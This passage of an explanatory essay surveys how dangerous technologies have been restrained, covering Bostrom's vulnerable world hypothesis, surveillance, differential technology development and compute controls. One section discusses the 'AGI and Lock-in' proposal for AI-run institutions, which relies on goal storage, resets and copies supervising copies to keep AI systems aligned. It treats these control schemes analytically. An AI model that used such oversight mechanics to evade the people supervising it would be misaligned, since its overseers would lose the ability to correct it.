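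IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that Stardust planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April. A moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity discourages large-scale use but does not explicitly prohibit small commercial research. In September, Gruener's *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) announced a plan of 45 research activities to determine whether anyone could ever use the technology responsibly. Researchers and funders also met privately in Iceland, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Restraint at the third stage has held so far. In December, Kushnir's *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026) stated that the world had not decided whether to use the technology.

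The table applies Sandberg's conditions to all of these cases except challenge trials.

| Restrained technology | Large and visible, or obvious in use | Little demand | One body decides | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No | Yes | No | Banned in most countries |
| Weather as a weapon | Partly | Yes | No | Convention in force |
| Blinding lasers | Yes | Yes | No | Protocol in force |
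| Supersonic flight over US land | Yes | No | Yes | Repeal proposed |
| New US reactors | Yes | No | Yes | Rules under revision |
| Stratospheric particles | Yes, at full scale | No | No | Unused, with research growing |

The controls on cloning and the two kinds of weapon have lasted mainly because demand is low. People did want faster airliners and more reactors, and the controls on those relied on national regulators. A single regulator makes a control easier to enforce but also easier to lift. In both cases, one president began reversing the controls by executive order.

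### Beyond fifty years

AI Impacts concedes that most of the historical evidence is for global pauses of about 50 years. Heninger considers this useful for judging a pause of 100 years and much less useful for judging one of 1,000. But the figure is partly due to how young the technologies are. Commercial nuclear power dates from the 1950s, so no restraint on it could have lasted a century. A restraint still in force after 50 years may last longer, and treating 50 years as its lifespan would repeat the mistake in Kelly's chart. However, the supersonic ban and the near-halt in American reactor building both began to ease after about 50 years.

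Heninger proposes keeping a control going for much longer by building an institution that lasts a generation and then persuading the next generation to maintain it. He doubts that a global police state would last longer, because it too would collapse if its elite stopped believing in it. Persuasion would have to succeed very reliably. If a generation lasts 25 years and each has a 95% chance of persuading the next, the control has a 13% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If each has a 99% chance, the control's chance of surviving rises to 67%.

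Italy has renewed its rejection of nuclear power once. Italians first voted against it in a 1987 referendum, after the Chernobyl disaster. In 2011 a new government wanted to build reactors, and 94% of voters rejected the plan, but the Fukushima disaster had happened only months earlier. Korzekwa notes that opponents of a technology cite such accidents for decades, and he thinks the accidents help preserve norms. A control that prevented every accident might therefore be harder to pass on to the next generation, which would have no disaster of its own to remember.

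## The view that only much stronger global governance could cover every dangerous technology

Maas and AI Impacts describe restraints on one technology at a time. In a 2000 essay in *Wired* magazine, Bill Joy proposed giving up dangerous work in three fields together: genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of molecules).

Joy thought these fields could prove more dangerous than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Those weapons had mostly needed rare materials or large facilities, but individuals or small groups might be able to misuse the new technologies with little more than knowledge. The products might also copy themselves, so a single accident or attack could keep spreading. He wanted people to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge and cited America's decision to give up biological weapons as a precedent. Inspectors would have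 to check companies as well as governments, which he admitted would conflict with privacy and trade secrets.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had helped prompt Joy's essay, gave his fullest reply in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that progress in these fields comes from many small, mostly useful steps across many industries, so only a worldwide totalitarian system could stop it. He thought a weaker ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. Kurzweil did accept narrow bans, such as one on tiny machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Joy had not asked for an end to all work in the three fields, so they disagreed partly about how well a ban can separate dangerous research from the rest.

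Kurzweil argued against broad relinquishment because it would need totalitarian enforcement. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether the world might need something close to such enforcement anyway.

### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks nobody has drawn one so far because of luck rather than care.

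His main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion without rare materials, by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. If the US government had banned nuclear physics, the researchers it dismissed would have tried to work out why, and scientists abroad would have found the method for themselves. Governments might eventually have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after attackers had destroyed several cities.

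The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people, which as a share of the population is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the 1918 influenza.

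The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes their actions. States also have no reliable way to solve global problems when vital national security interests are at stake. The world contains a great many people and states, with the usual range of human motives. Most act partly out of self-interest, but a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it.

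The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed, since people could leave the default condition. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. The technological completion conjecture has the same weakness. Nielsen still thinks that knowledge of fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons can make the hypothesis more or less plausible.

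### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom says a civilisation has a "type-1 vulnerability" if mass destruction becomes too easy for individuals or small groups, as in the example of glass and metal. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage one attack can do. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead make a germ able to kill billions in that year, civilisation would probably be gone within a few years.

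In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to use their destructive power. During the Cold War, neither superpower could expect to destroy all of the other's missile submarines in a surprise attack, so striking first remained very dangerous. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped fairly unharmed, and fear of the other side could then have been enough to start a war.

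A type-2b vulnerability arises when many people each do a little damage. An example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, in which the world would be heading for 15 or 20°C of warming instead of about 3°C. No single driver or farmer could cause the disaster, but they would all have reasons to contribute to it.

The last category, type 0, covers accidents with technologies that seemed worth using. For instance, a physics experiment might accidentally convert the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but calculations can be wrong. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb would yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

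### Why giving up technologies one by one has limited promise

Like Kurzweil, Bostrom does not think technology in general can be halted. Invention would have to stop almost everywhere, and he would consider the resulting permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. But he favours giving up particularly dangerous lines of work, such as laser isotope separation, which could let people enrich uranium with less energy and in smaller plants. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that danger. He also wants to slow dangerous technologies relative to protective ones.

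He doubts such measures because each covers only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. Censorship fails once somebody else makes the same discovery. Controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already widely available. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

Reducing the number of people who want mass destruction would also help only a little. Bostrom estimates that halving this "apocalyptic residual" would cut the type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how destructive a new technology would be, so devastating civilisation could take one attacker or thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of four successive powers of ten, halving the number of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, or 7.5% of that range.

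### What policing and global governance would each prevent

Bostrom concludes that a general solution would need two capacities the world lacks. One is preventive policing good enough to stop nearly any individual or small group before they commit a forbidden act. The other is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate even when they have strong reasons not to.

The policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If 8,000 people each tried to destroy a city, police who stopped 99% of them would still leave 80 cities destroyed, and police who stopped 99.99% would leave about one. Even a 99.99% success rate would be too low for a technology that could kill billions in a single use.

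To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings in real time and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. If this cost $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which he puts at less than 1% of world economic output.

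The table shows how far each capacity would help with each type of vulnerability.

| Type of vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| 1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Essential | Needed if some states refuse to police |
| 2a: powerful states gain by attacking | Little help, and might make conflict worse | Essential |
| 2b: many small harms add up | Usually unnecessary, since penalties can come later | Needed to stop states from leaving the effort to others |
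| 0: an accepted technology hides a danger | Little help | Helps only if it makes decisions more cautious |

Some dangers would require both capacities. If one malicious person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any state that failed to monitor its own people would endanger the rest of the world. Bostrom says this would be unacceptable even if the state refused in order to protect a constitutional right to privacy. A global authority would then have to compel the state to monitor its people.

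He claims that the two capacities together would protect against most vulnerabilities and so make it safe to continue developing technology. The clearest gap is technologies with hidden dangers. By his definition, even well-coordinated decision-makers would go ahead with such a technology, because they would believe that its benefits outweighed its harms.

### What the argument does not endorse

Bostrom says the hypothesis gives one reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, and that this reason is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. He does not conclude that anyone should build the Panopticon or a world government. He deliberately leaves out most of the reasons against them, and warns readers not to assume he thinks those reasons are weak. For example, surveillance could help despots survive rebellions or let an intolerant majority impose its views. A special interest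 that captured a world government might never allow the experiments that would reveal a better system.

The capacities Bostrom has in mind are also narrow. Police would need to be able to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns, and global institutions would need to settle only those disputes that could end in devastation. But the institutions would not need to be legitimate for his argument to hold. In theory, a single superpower able to impose its will on everyone else in an emergency would be enough. He suggests modest first steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

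Bostrom argues against waiting until a particular danger appears, because treaties can take decades, whereas somebody could post an easy method of mass destruction online and leave governments only hours or days to respond. The superpowers acknowledged the risk of nuclear war for decades, yet disarmed only to a limited extent. He suggests that governments could build a surveillance system early and use it as little as possible until they needed it. He admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", with a risk that somebody would use the system to impose totalitarian rule. However, he thinks a carefully designed system might prevent a frightened government from building a worse one in a crisis.

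### Inventions that protect against other inventions

The simplest version of the urn model treats each invention as an independent draw. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that some inventions are antidotes to others. Strict surveillance of laboratories might prevent bioterrorism, but so might cheap, effective vaccines or better masks and protective clothing. The essay argues that if every black ball has at least one antidote, faster and broader research can reduce the danger.

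Broader research means drawing several balls at once, so the antidote is more likely to arrive with the danger. This effect is small unless people draw a large part of the urn each time. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one danger and its antidote. Drawing one ball at a time gives a 50% chance of getting the danger before the antidote. That chance falls to 44% with two balls at a time and 28% with five. In an urn of 1,000 balls, drawing two at a time lowers it only to 49.95%, and drawing 100 at a time to 45%.

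The case for speed is stronger, since faster research shortens the wait between a danger and its antidote. But it also gives police and lawmakers less time to deal with each new technology. If an attacker could strike within a week, research would have to become enormously faster to help.

Bostrom had already allowed for antidotes. In his account, a vulnerability begins when somebody makes a dangerous discovery and ends when protection becomes affordable. He also suggests that a more realistic urn would have elastic bands tying some balls together. He and *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* disagree about whether protection is always possible. The paper assumes that a civilisation with every possible technology would be safe, whereas Bostrom thinks some dangers, perhaps including nuclear weapons, may have no adequate protection. If most dangers have antidotes, people would need his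 remedies less often, but his argument would still apply if even one severe danger had none.

### Steering research

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, complains that policing and global governance act only once a dangerous technology exists. To supplement Bostrom's remedies, he proposes mapping the space of possible technologies to find the dangerous ones, Bostrom's "black balls", in advance so that they can be left undeveloped. He hopes the map could be useful without covering every detail, just as a mechanic can repair a car without knowing every part because he knows what each group of parts does and which ones tend to fail. He notes that researchers have already combined methods such as expert surveys and patent analysis to rank technologies in the aerospace industry.

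Such a map could help with dangers that resemble known ones, such as easier ways to enrich uranium, but it would help much less with surprises. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, where nobody has ever seen a fire. A planet-wide fire would seem absurd to the inhabitants until they understood the chemistry, and by then they could easily start one. He has done only basic checks of the chemistry, but the example shows how the knowledge needed to recognise a danger could be most of what someone needs to cause it. Publishing a map of black balls might therefore help the people it was meant to stop.

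Even after researchers had marked a line of work on the map as too dangerous, somebody would still have to stop it in every country, which is the problem Joy's proposal faced. But if the map identified a few dangers that all needed the same rare equipment, governments could control that equipment without watching everyone.

### Surveillance and the abuse of power

A government able to stop anyone from preparing an attack could also stop anyone from organising an opposition party. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk, because states have caused the events that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed more than 10% of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government would also have reasons to develop nuclear weapons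 and powerful AI for its own use, and to suppress harmless inventions that might weaken its hold on power.

The essay adds that a government that can solve a problem may not do so. States could tax pollution within their own borders, but few have national carbon taxes, and most subsidise cars and fossil fuels. This is a good answer to Bostrom's remark that effective global governance would make the solution to an arms race "trivial". The historical comparison is less decisive, because the Mongol conquests were wars of the kind that a world government is supposed to prevent, and no past state faced a technology that let one person kill millions. History shows that stronger global governance would be dangerous, but not that it would be more dangerous than the threats it is meant to remove.

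Ćirković fears that oppressive enforcement would also produce more people who want to destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. A novel is poor evidence of how often this happens. If Bostrom's estimate for halving the apocalyptic residual also works in reverse, doubling the residual would raise the type-1 risk only modestly. The effect would then be a drawback of surveillance, but probably not a decisive one.

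Bostrom suggests reducing the risk of abuse through "structured transparency". Several independent bodies would have to give permission before the system could operate, and officials would see only the information they legitimately needed. He thinks this may be technically possible but leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve it.

Nielsen doubts that safety would be worth living under Big Brother and suspects that there are other solutions. He nevertheless asks, as a goal for research, whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", with very strong guarantees that it would protect liberty while suppressing catastrophic risks. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than East Germany's secret police knew about most citizens, yet seems to do much less harm. But he acknowledges that Apple does not have the power of life and death over him. Bostrom's system would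 need the power to arrest people. Nielsen does not offer a design, but he notes that most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, so designers have obvious improvements to try.

### Could such an order be permanent?

A system of global governance meant to cover every dangerous technology would have to last as long as people can invent or rebuild one. Heninger of AI Impacts doubted that a global police state could last that long, because its elite might lose faith in it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that advanced AI could remove this weakness. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution with AGI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. One goal they mention is enforcing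 a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask a long-dead author how to apply them to a new technology. But people could store an AI system that had learned the rules' purpose in detail, and restart it to ask for its judgment whenever a hard case arose. They could also correct errors in the stored data by comparing digital copies. If each copy has a 1% chance of corruption between checks and the errors are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five. Keeping copies in many places would protect the data from local disasters.

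The institution would also have to keep acting on its goals. Today it would need human staff, whose desires may differ from those goals, but AI systems could do all the essential work. Their goals might still drift, because they would have to keep learning about the world. Finnveden and colleagues suggest often resetting the systems to a tested state and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For important decisions, the institution could start several fresh copies, brief them differently and compare their answers.

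Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. If, as the paper assumes, it starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, it could run far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and use as many as it needed to watch anyone who might threaten it.

These measures address the main reasons why past governments fell or changed. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Other states destroyed Hitler's Reich after 12 years, though he had promised it would last a thousand. Japan had almost eliminated guns, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. AI systems would not age or leave their posts to successors with different views, and loyal ones would not join a coup. But ageing may matter less than one would think. According to an analysis by Sandberg that Finnveden and colleagues cite, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years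 longer if nobody aged.

They also point out that the institution would not need to be very stable at first. Its founders could make it likely to last a few decades, then use that time to make it likely to last a few centuries, so its failure rate would fall as it aged.

### The assumptions behind permanence

Finnveden and colleagues argue that a permanent institution is feasible, but they don't claim that anyone is likely to build one. They are fairly sure that AI could store goals and that a dominant institution could defend itself. They are less sure that people can solve the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals. They think solving a simpler version would be enough, because a dominant institution could take its time, use slow and expensive checks, and forbid rival systems.

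Copies of one AI system share a design, so a single flaw or cyberattack could affect them all. Finnveden and colleagues are most uncertain about cybersecurity when judging how much control the institution would need over threats to its dominance. They also cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, an institution would have a 37% chance of surviving a million years. They expect AI systems to do better, because the systems could keep working through years without sunlight if they had another source of energy.

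The political assumption may be the hardest to satisfy. A large majority of the world's economic and military powers would have to create the institution and enable it to defend itself against them. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably reach such agreements. Finnveden and colleagues speculate that rival states could jointly design AI systems to enforce a compromise. Each state would still have to trust the design before giving up its ability to resist.

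Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a similar arrangement, in which decision-makers give an AGI the goal of enforcing a constitution and the power to do so. Its author is not very confident that this will happen, but thinks it is likely enough that trying to influence the result is worthwhile.

### When a permanent control is mistaken

An institution that could preserve a good control for a million years could do the same for a bad one. Suppose it banned a whole area of biology to prevent engineered pandemics, but the banned research would have led to a treatment for all of them. People could repeal an ordinary law once they realised this, but an institution built to resist changes in its goals might treat the case for repeal as a threat. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution very worried about such changes could halt progress in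 philosophy, or even all technological progress. This would make it more stable but less likely to discover its own mistakes.

An order that covered the whole world would also leave people no rival system to compare it with. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom Finnveden and colleagues cite, argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

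Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could be stable against everything except approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Regular reviews would be one way to do this, but each review could end a good control by mistake. For illustration, the table uses a 99% chance that a review renews a good control and a 30% chance that it ends a mistaken one.

| Time between reviews | Chance that a good control survives 1,000 years of reviews | Average time until a review ends a mistaken control |
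|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 37% | 33 years |
| 25 years | 67% | 83 years |
| 50 years | 82% | 167 years |
| 100 years | 90% | 333 years |
| No reviews | 100% | Never |

More frequent reviews end mistaken controls sooner but make good ones less likely to last. If a control lapses unless reviewers agree to renew it, a few opponents may be able to end it by blocking a decision. If it continues unless they agree to repeal it, a few supporters can keep a mistaken control in force.

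Dividing powers creates a different problem, because it can block justified actions. Suppose three independent bodies oversee a surveillance system, and each has a 10% chance of approving an abusive request and a 10% chance of refusing a justified one. If all three must agree, only 0.1% of abusive requests succeed, but the system fails to act on 27% of justified ones. If two out of three are enough, both figures are 2.8%. That error rate would be low for most institutions but is far too high for police who must stop 99.99% of attacks. Letting the bodies act first and answer for it later would reduce delays but also weaken the protection against abuse.

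Requiring several bodies to agree before anyone changes the control makes it last longer, along with any mistake in it. Dividing power between countries is harder still. If each great power could switch off enforcement on its own territory, it would be harder for a world government to abuse them all, but any one of them could again shelter the research that the system was meant to stop.

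## The view that controls should buy time for defences

A permanent control must never fail, and it also preserves any mistake built into it. Some writers therefore argue that a control only needs to last until there is protection against the technology, because it can then fail without disaster. People who take this view can accept the completion conjecture and expect somebody to obtain the dangerous capability eventually. They want defences to be in place by then.

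Sandberg gives an example of how much the order of inventions can matter. He sees no strong reason why people had to start crossing oceans before they had vaccines. He thinks the New World would have escaped its massive pandemics if vaccines had come first.

He also finds an early version of the strategy in ancient China, where the followers of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped besieged cities, hoping to make aggression impractical. Nielsen (2024) traces the modern term, "differential technological development", to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Sandberg developed the idea into advice for governments and research funders. In their version, differential technology development means changing when technologies arrive so that one can reduce another's risks. In their announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum,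 *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, they also see merit in counting methods and institutions as technologies.

### Three kinds of helpful technology

Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s, for instance, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks called permissive action links to make misuse harder. Companies that make DNA to order can screen the sequences customers request. Sandberg wants research into better screening, because comparing orders with a list of known pathogens will miss new ones.

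Defensive technologies reduce the harm from a dangerous technology without changing the technology itself. Seat belts and airbags do this for cars. A universal vaccine could protect people against a whole class of viruses, including altered strains that nobody has made yet.

Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total shipped, a rate that cuts the price by almost 90% after ten doublings. But a substitute helps only if people want the original for its benefits, so a safer germ would not satisfy someone who wants the original because it kills.

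Scientists usually resist cuts to their field but welcome new money, so Sandberg expects governments to find it easier to speed up protective research than to restrict dangerous research. The arithmetic behind the unilateralist's curse also helps useful projects that need only one willing funder. If ten funders each have a 10% chance of recognising such a project's value, the chance that at least one pays for it is 65%.

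### The race between a threat and its defence

Suppose a threat will arrive in 10 years and the defence against it in 14. Without a control, people would be exposed for four years. A control that delays the threat by four years without delaying the defence would prevent this exposure. If extra funding brings the defence forward by two years, the control needs to delay the threat by only two.

However, work on a threat and work on its defence often need the same laboratories, samples or computers, so a control may slow both. For the defence to be ready in time, the control must then delay the threat by four years more than it delays the defence. If a control instead halves the speed of all research in the field, the threat arrives in year 20 rather than year 10 and the defence in year 28 rather than year 14, so the gap grows from four years to eight.

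| Effect of the control | Threat arrives | Defence arrives | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | Year 10 | Year 14 | 4 |
| Delays the threat by 4 years | Year 14 | Year 14 | 0 |
| Delays the threat by 4 years and the defence by 2 | Year 14 | Year 16 | 2 |
| Delays both by 4 years | Year 14 | Year 18 | 4 |
| Halves the speed of both | Year 20 | Year 28 | 8 |
| Delays the threat by 4 years, but no defence is possible | Year 14 | Never | No end |

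Bans on recreational drugs held back scientists more than illegal producers. A control meant to buy time for defences should therefore exempt defensive work where possible, though people can use an exemption as cover for forbidden work.

If no defence is possible, four more years of safety are still worth having, but the control would have to last indefinitely to prevent the harm.

Real arrival dates are uncertain. Suppose that the threat is ready and only the control holds it back. Each year the control has a small chance h of failing, and the defence has a small, independent chance g of arriving. The chance that the defence comes first is then close to

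g / (g + h)

If a defence has a 5% chance of arriving each year and the control has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that the defence arrives first is 83%. A control with a fixed failure rate will eventually fail, but it may well last until a defence is ready. Only the ratio of the two rates matters, so halving the failure rate or doubling the yearly chance of a defence would each raise the 83% to 91%. If there is only an even chance that any defence is possible, the 83% falls to 42%.

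Computer security is already in a race like this, because fully developed quantum computers could break nearly all current encryption. America's National Security Agency, Google and others are trying to put resistant encryption in place first, and Sandberg considers this effort a clear example of differential technology development. They have time, without any government ban, because quantum computers are hard to build. Defenders will not have such a long and obvious warning of most dangerous technologies.

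### "When, not whether"

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (February 2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, apply this reasoning to AI. As chips and methods improve, an AI capability that only a few rich developers can afford slowly comes within reach of everyone else. Controls on compute may therefore influence "not whether but when" people get it, as well as who gets it and for what purpose. They raised this as a question for further research and asked what governments could do with the time gained. In their conclusion, they recommend using powerful, controllable hardware to develop defences against the AI systems that people will later be able to run on hardware nobody can control.

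The plan depends on the leading developers staying ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the developers with the most compute will probably be the first to discover dangerous capabilities. Once those developers have told governments about a capability, governments should start making society more resilient before it spreads. A control on compute could delay the spread, but in the meantime only a few companies or states would have the most dangerous systems, and defenders would have to trust them.

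Two papers leave open how much time such controls can buy. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms. Looser limits might then buy little time, because other developers would soon need less compute to reach the same capability. The paper recommends combining limits on compute with other measures, such as legal ones, and acknowledges that the limits would delay the benefits of AI along with the risks. If those benefits include better defences, the limits would delay the defences as well as the threat. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question whether controlling compute is viable, and in particular whether the US government can keep uncooperative foreign actors from getting enough compute for dangerous models.

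### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposes a version of this strategy that relies less on central control. He calls it d/acc, where "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. The cryptocurrency news site Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans for saving the world involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

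In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) says he wants people to accelerate technology that improves defence more than attack, and that spreads power, as in democratic Switzerland, instead of concentrating it, as in a medieval lord's castle. The signs of progress he lists include open-source vaccines, growing interest in clean indoor air, and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours used its interview with Buterin to advertise a start-up programme for defensive technologies. The programme covers founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000.

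Air-cleaning equipment suits this approach well because any school or office can install it without waiting for a treaty, and it could protect against airborne germs that nobody has identified. Other defences need a central authority. For example, a screening rule for DNA orders achieves little if customers can switch to a company that ignores it.

Buterin would combine defences with other measures. According to the news site Coinlive, his two main strategies for AI safety are to make users, deployers and developers of AI responsible for harm, and to create a global "soft pause" mechanism for industrial computing hardware. Somebody would need the authority to start and end the pause, so his programme would reduce the need for central control but still require some.

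### Whether more investment helps the defender

Faster progress in general gives both attackers and defenders better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, study what happens when both sides increase their investment together. They define the balance of offence and defence as how easy it is to attack compared with defending, which one can measure by how well an attacker does against a defender with equal resources. In their simple models of invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

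In an invasion between two small armies, the attacker can concentrate its troops where the defender has few or none. If both armies are larger, the defender can cover the whole front. Only so many attackers can usefully crowd into one place, and by a common rule of thumb they must outnumber the defenders there three to one to break through. Germany defeated France in 1940 with a plan that took advantage of a gap in the French fortifications. The French had fortified part of their eastern border but did not extend the line along the Belgian frontier, apparently in large part because of the cost.

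The model of cyberattacks concerns "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders have not. Suppose that a system has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defenders find and repair D, with each side searching at random. The expected number of flaws the attacker can still use is

A × (N − D) / N

If a system has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders each find 10, the attackers have 9 usable flaws on average. The number rises to 25 when each side finds 50, falls back to 9 when each finds 90, and reaches zero when the defenders have found them all. Better search tools for everybody would therefore make the system less secure before making it safer.

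A head start for defenders changes this greatly. If defenders have found 90 flaws by the time the attacker has found 10, the attacker can use only one of those 10 on average. A control that kept the best search tools from attackers for a few years could let defenders get past the dangerous middle stage before attackers enter it. A control that slowed both sides equally would prolong that stage.

The model leaves out the new flaws that programmers constantly add. On the other hand, it assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If they use similar automated tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, but they expect defenders to win in the long run if their tools find most flaws faster than new ones appear.

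They do not expect the same pattern everywhere. They think defence against drone swarms may follow it, but missile defence probably does not. The pattern depends on defenders being able to cover nearly all the points of attack and having the advantage where the two sides are equally strong. A defender who must stop every attack cannot assume that spending more will eventually be enough.

### How buying time could fail

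Some threats may have no adequate defence, as Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis allows. Pilz and his colleagues acknowledge that both oversight of compute and defensive measures may be inadequate if AI lets individuals do great harm, or if systems above some level of ability are inherently uncontrollable. Buying time can only delay the harm from such threats, and this view offers no way to identify them in advance.

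Governments may also back the wrong research, because people can misjudge what a technology will do. When asked whether the machine gun he had invented would make war more terrible, Hiram Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him his work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers then used a translation of his book when developing the stealth bomber.

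Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier. Physicists could tell from the energy in nuclear reactions how destructive nuclear weapons would be, and anyone can see the danger in making a deadly germ more contagious. He also thinks people often agree more about what makes a technology safer than about whether it is good. That seems right for vaccines and seat belts, but less convincing for technologies with many uses. Some people want advanced AI soon because it might protect against engineered diseases and other threats, while others consider AI itself the main threat. The two groups would disagree about which research to delay.

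Even a correct choice achieves nothing if nobody uses the time that controls provide. After officials ordered locks for nuclear weapons, military resentment delayed their proper use for many years, and some units may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. A control that works may also make a defence seem less urgent. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably delivered their technologies a decade or more sooner, but each received a noticeable share of a superpower's budget and was competing against a rival.

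A moratorium could guard against wasted time if it ended only when a defence had passed an agreed test, rather than on a fixed date. But it would become permanent if nobody built the defence.

### Evidence that would favour this view

The case for buying time would be stronger if people had developed good defences against most past dangers within a few decades, because controls have often lasted that long. Evidence that controls delay threats more than defences would also support it, but the drug bans suggest the opposite. In computer security, the most useful evidence would be a sustained fall in the number of serious flaws that attackers find before defenders do, even as both sides' tools improve.

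Permanent control would look more necessary if a danger still had no adequate defence after decades of well-funded work. It would also look more necessary if attackers could always overcome a new defence for less than it cost to build, because more time would not help defenders catch up.

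## Nuclear weapons: what eighty years of control have and have not prevented

Governments have been trying to control nuclear weapons since 1945, which makes this the longest major test of control over a single technology. In March 1963, when four countries had the bomb, President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) lists them as Russia, the United States, France, the United Kingdom, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. These countries had an estimated 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian.

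| Period | States that built or tested their first weapon | States that gave weapons up |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1964 | United States (1945), Soviet Union (1949), Britain (1952), France (1960), China (1964) | None |
| 1965–2006 | Israel (about 1967), India (1974), South Africa (about 1979), Pakistan (tested in 1998), North Korea (2006) | South Africa (by 1991), Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine (by 1996) |
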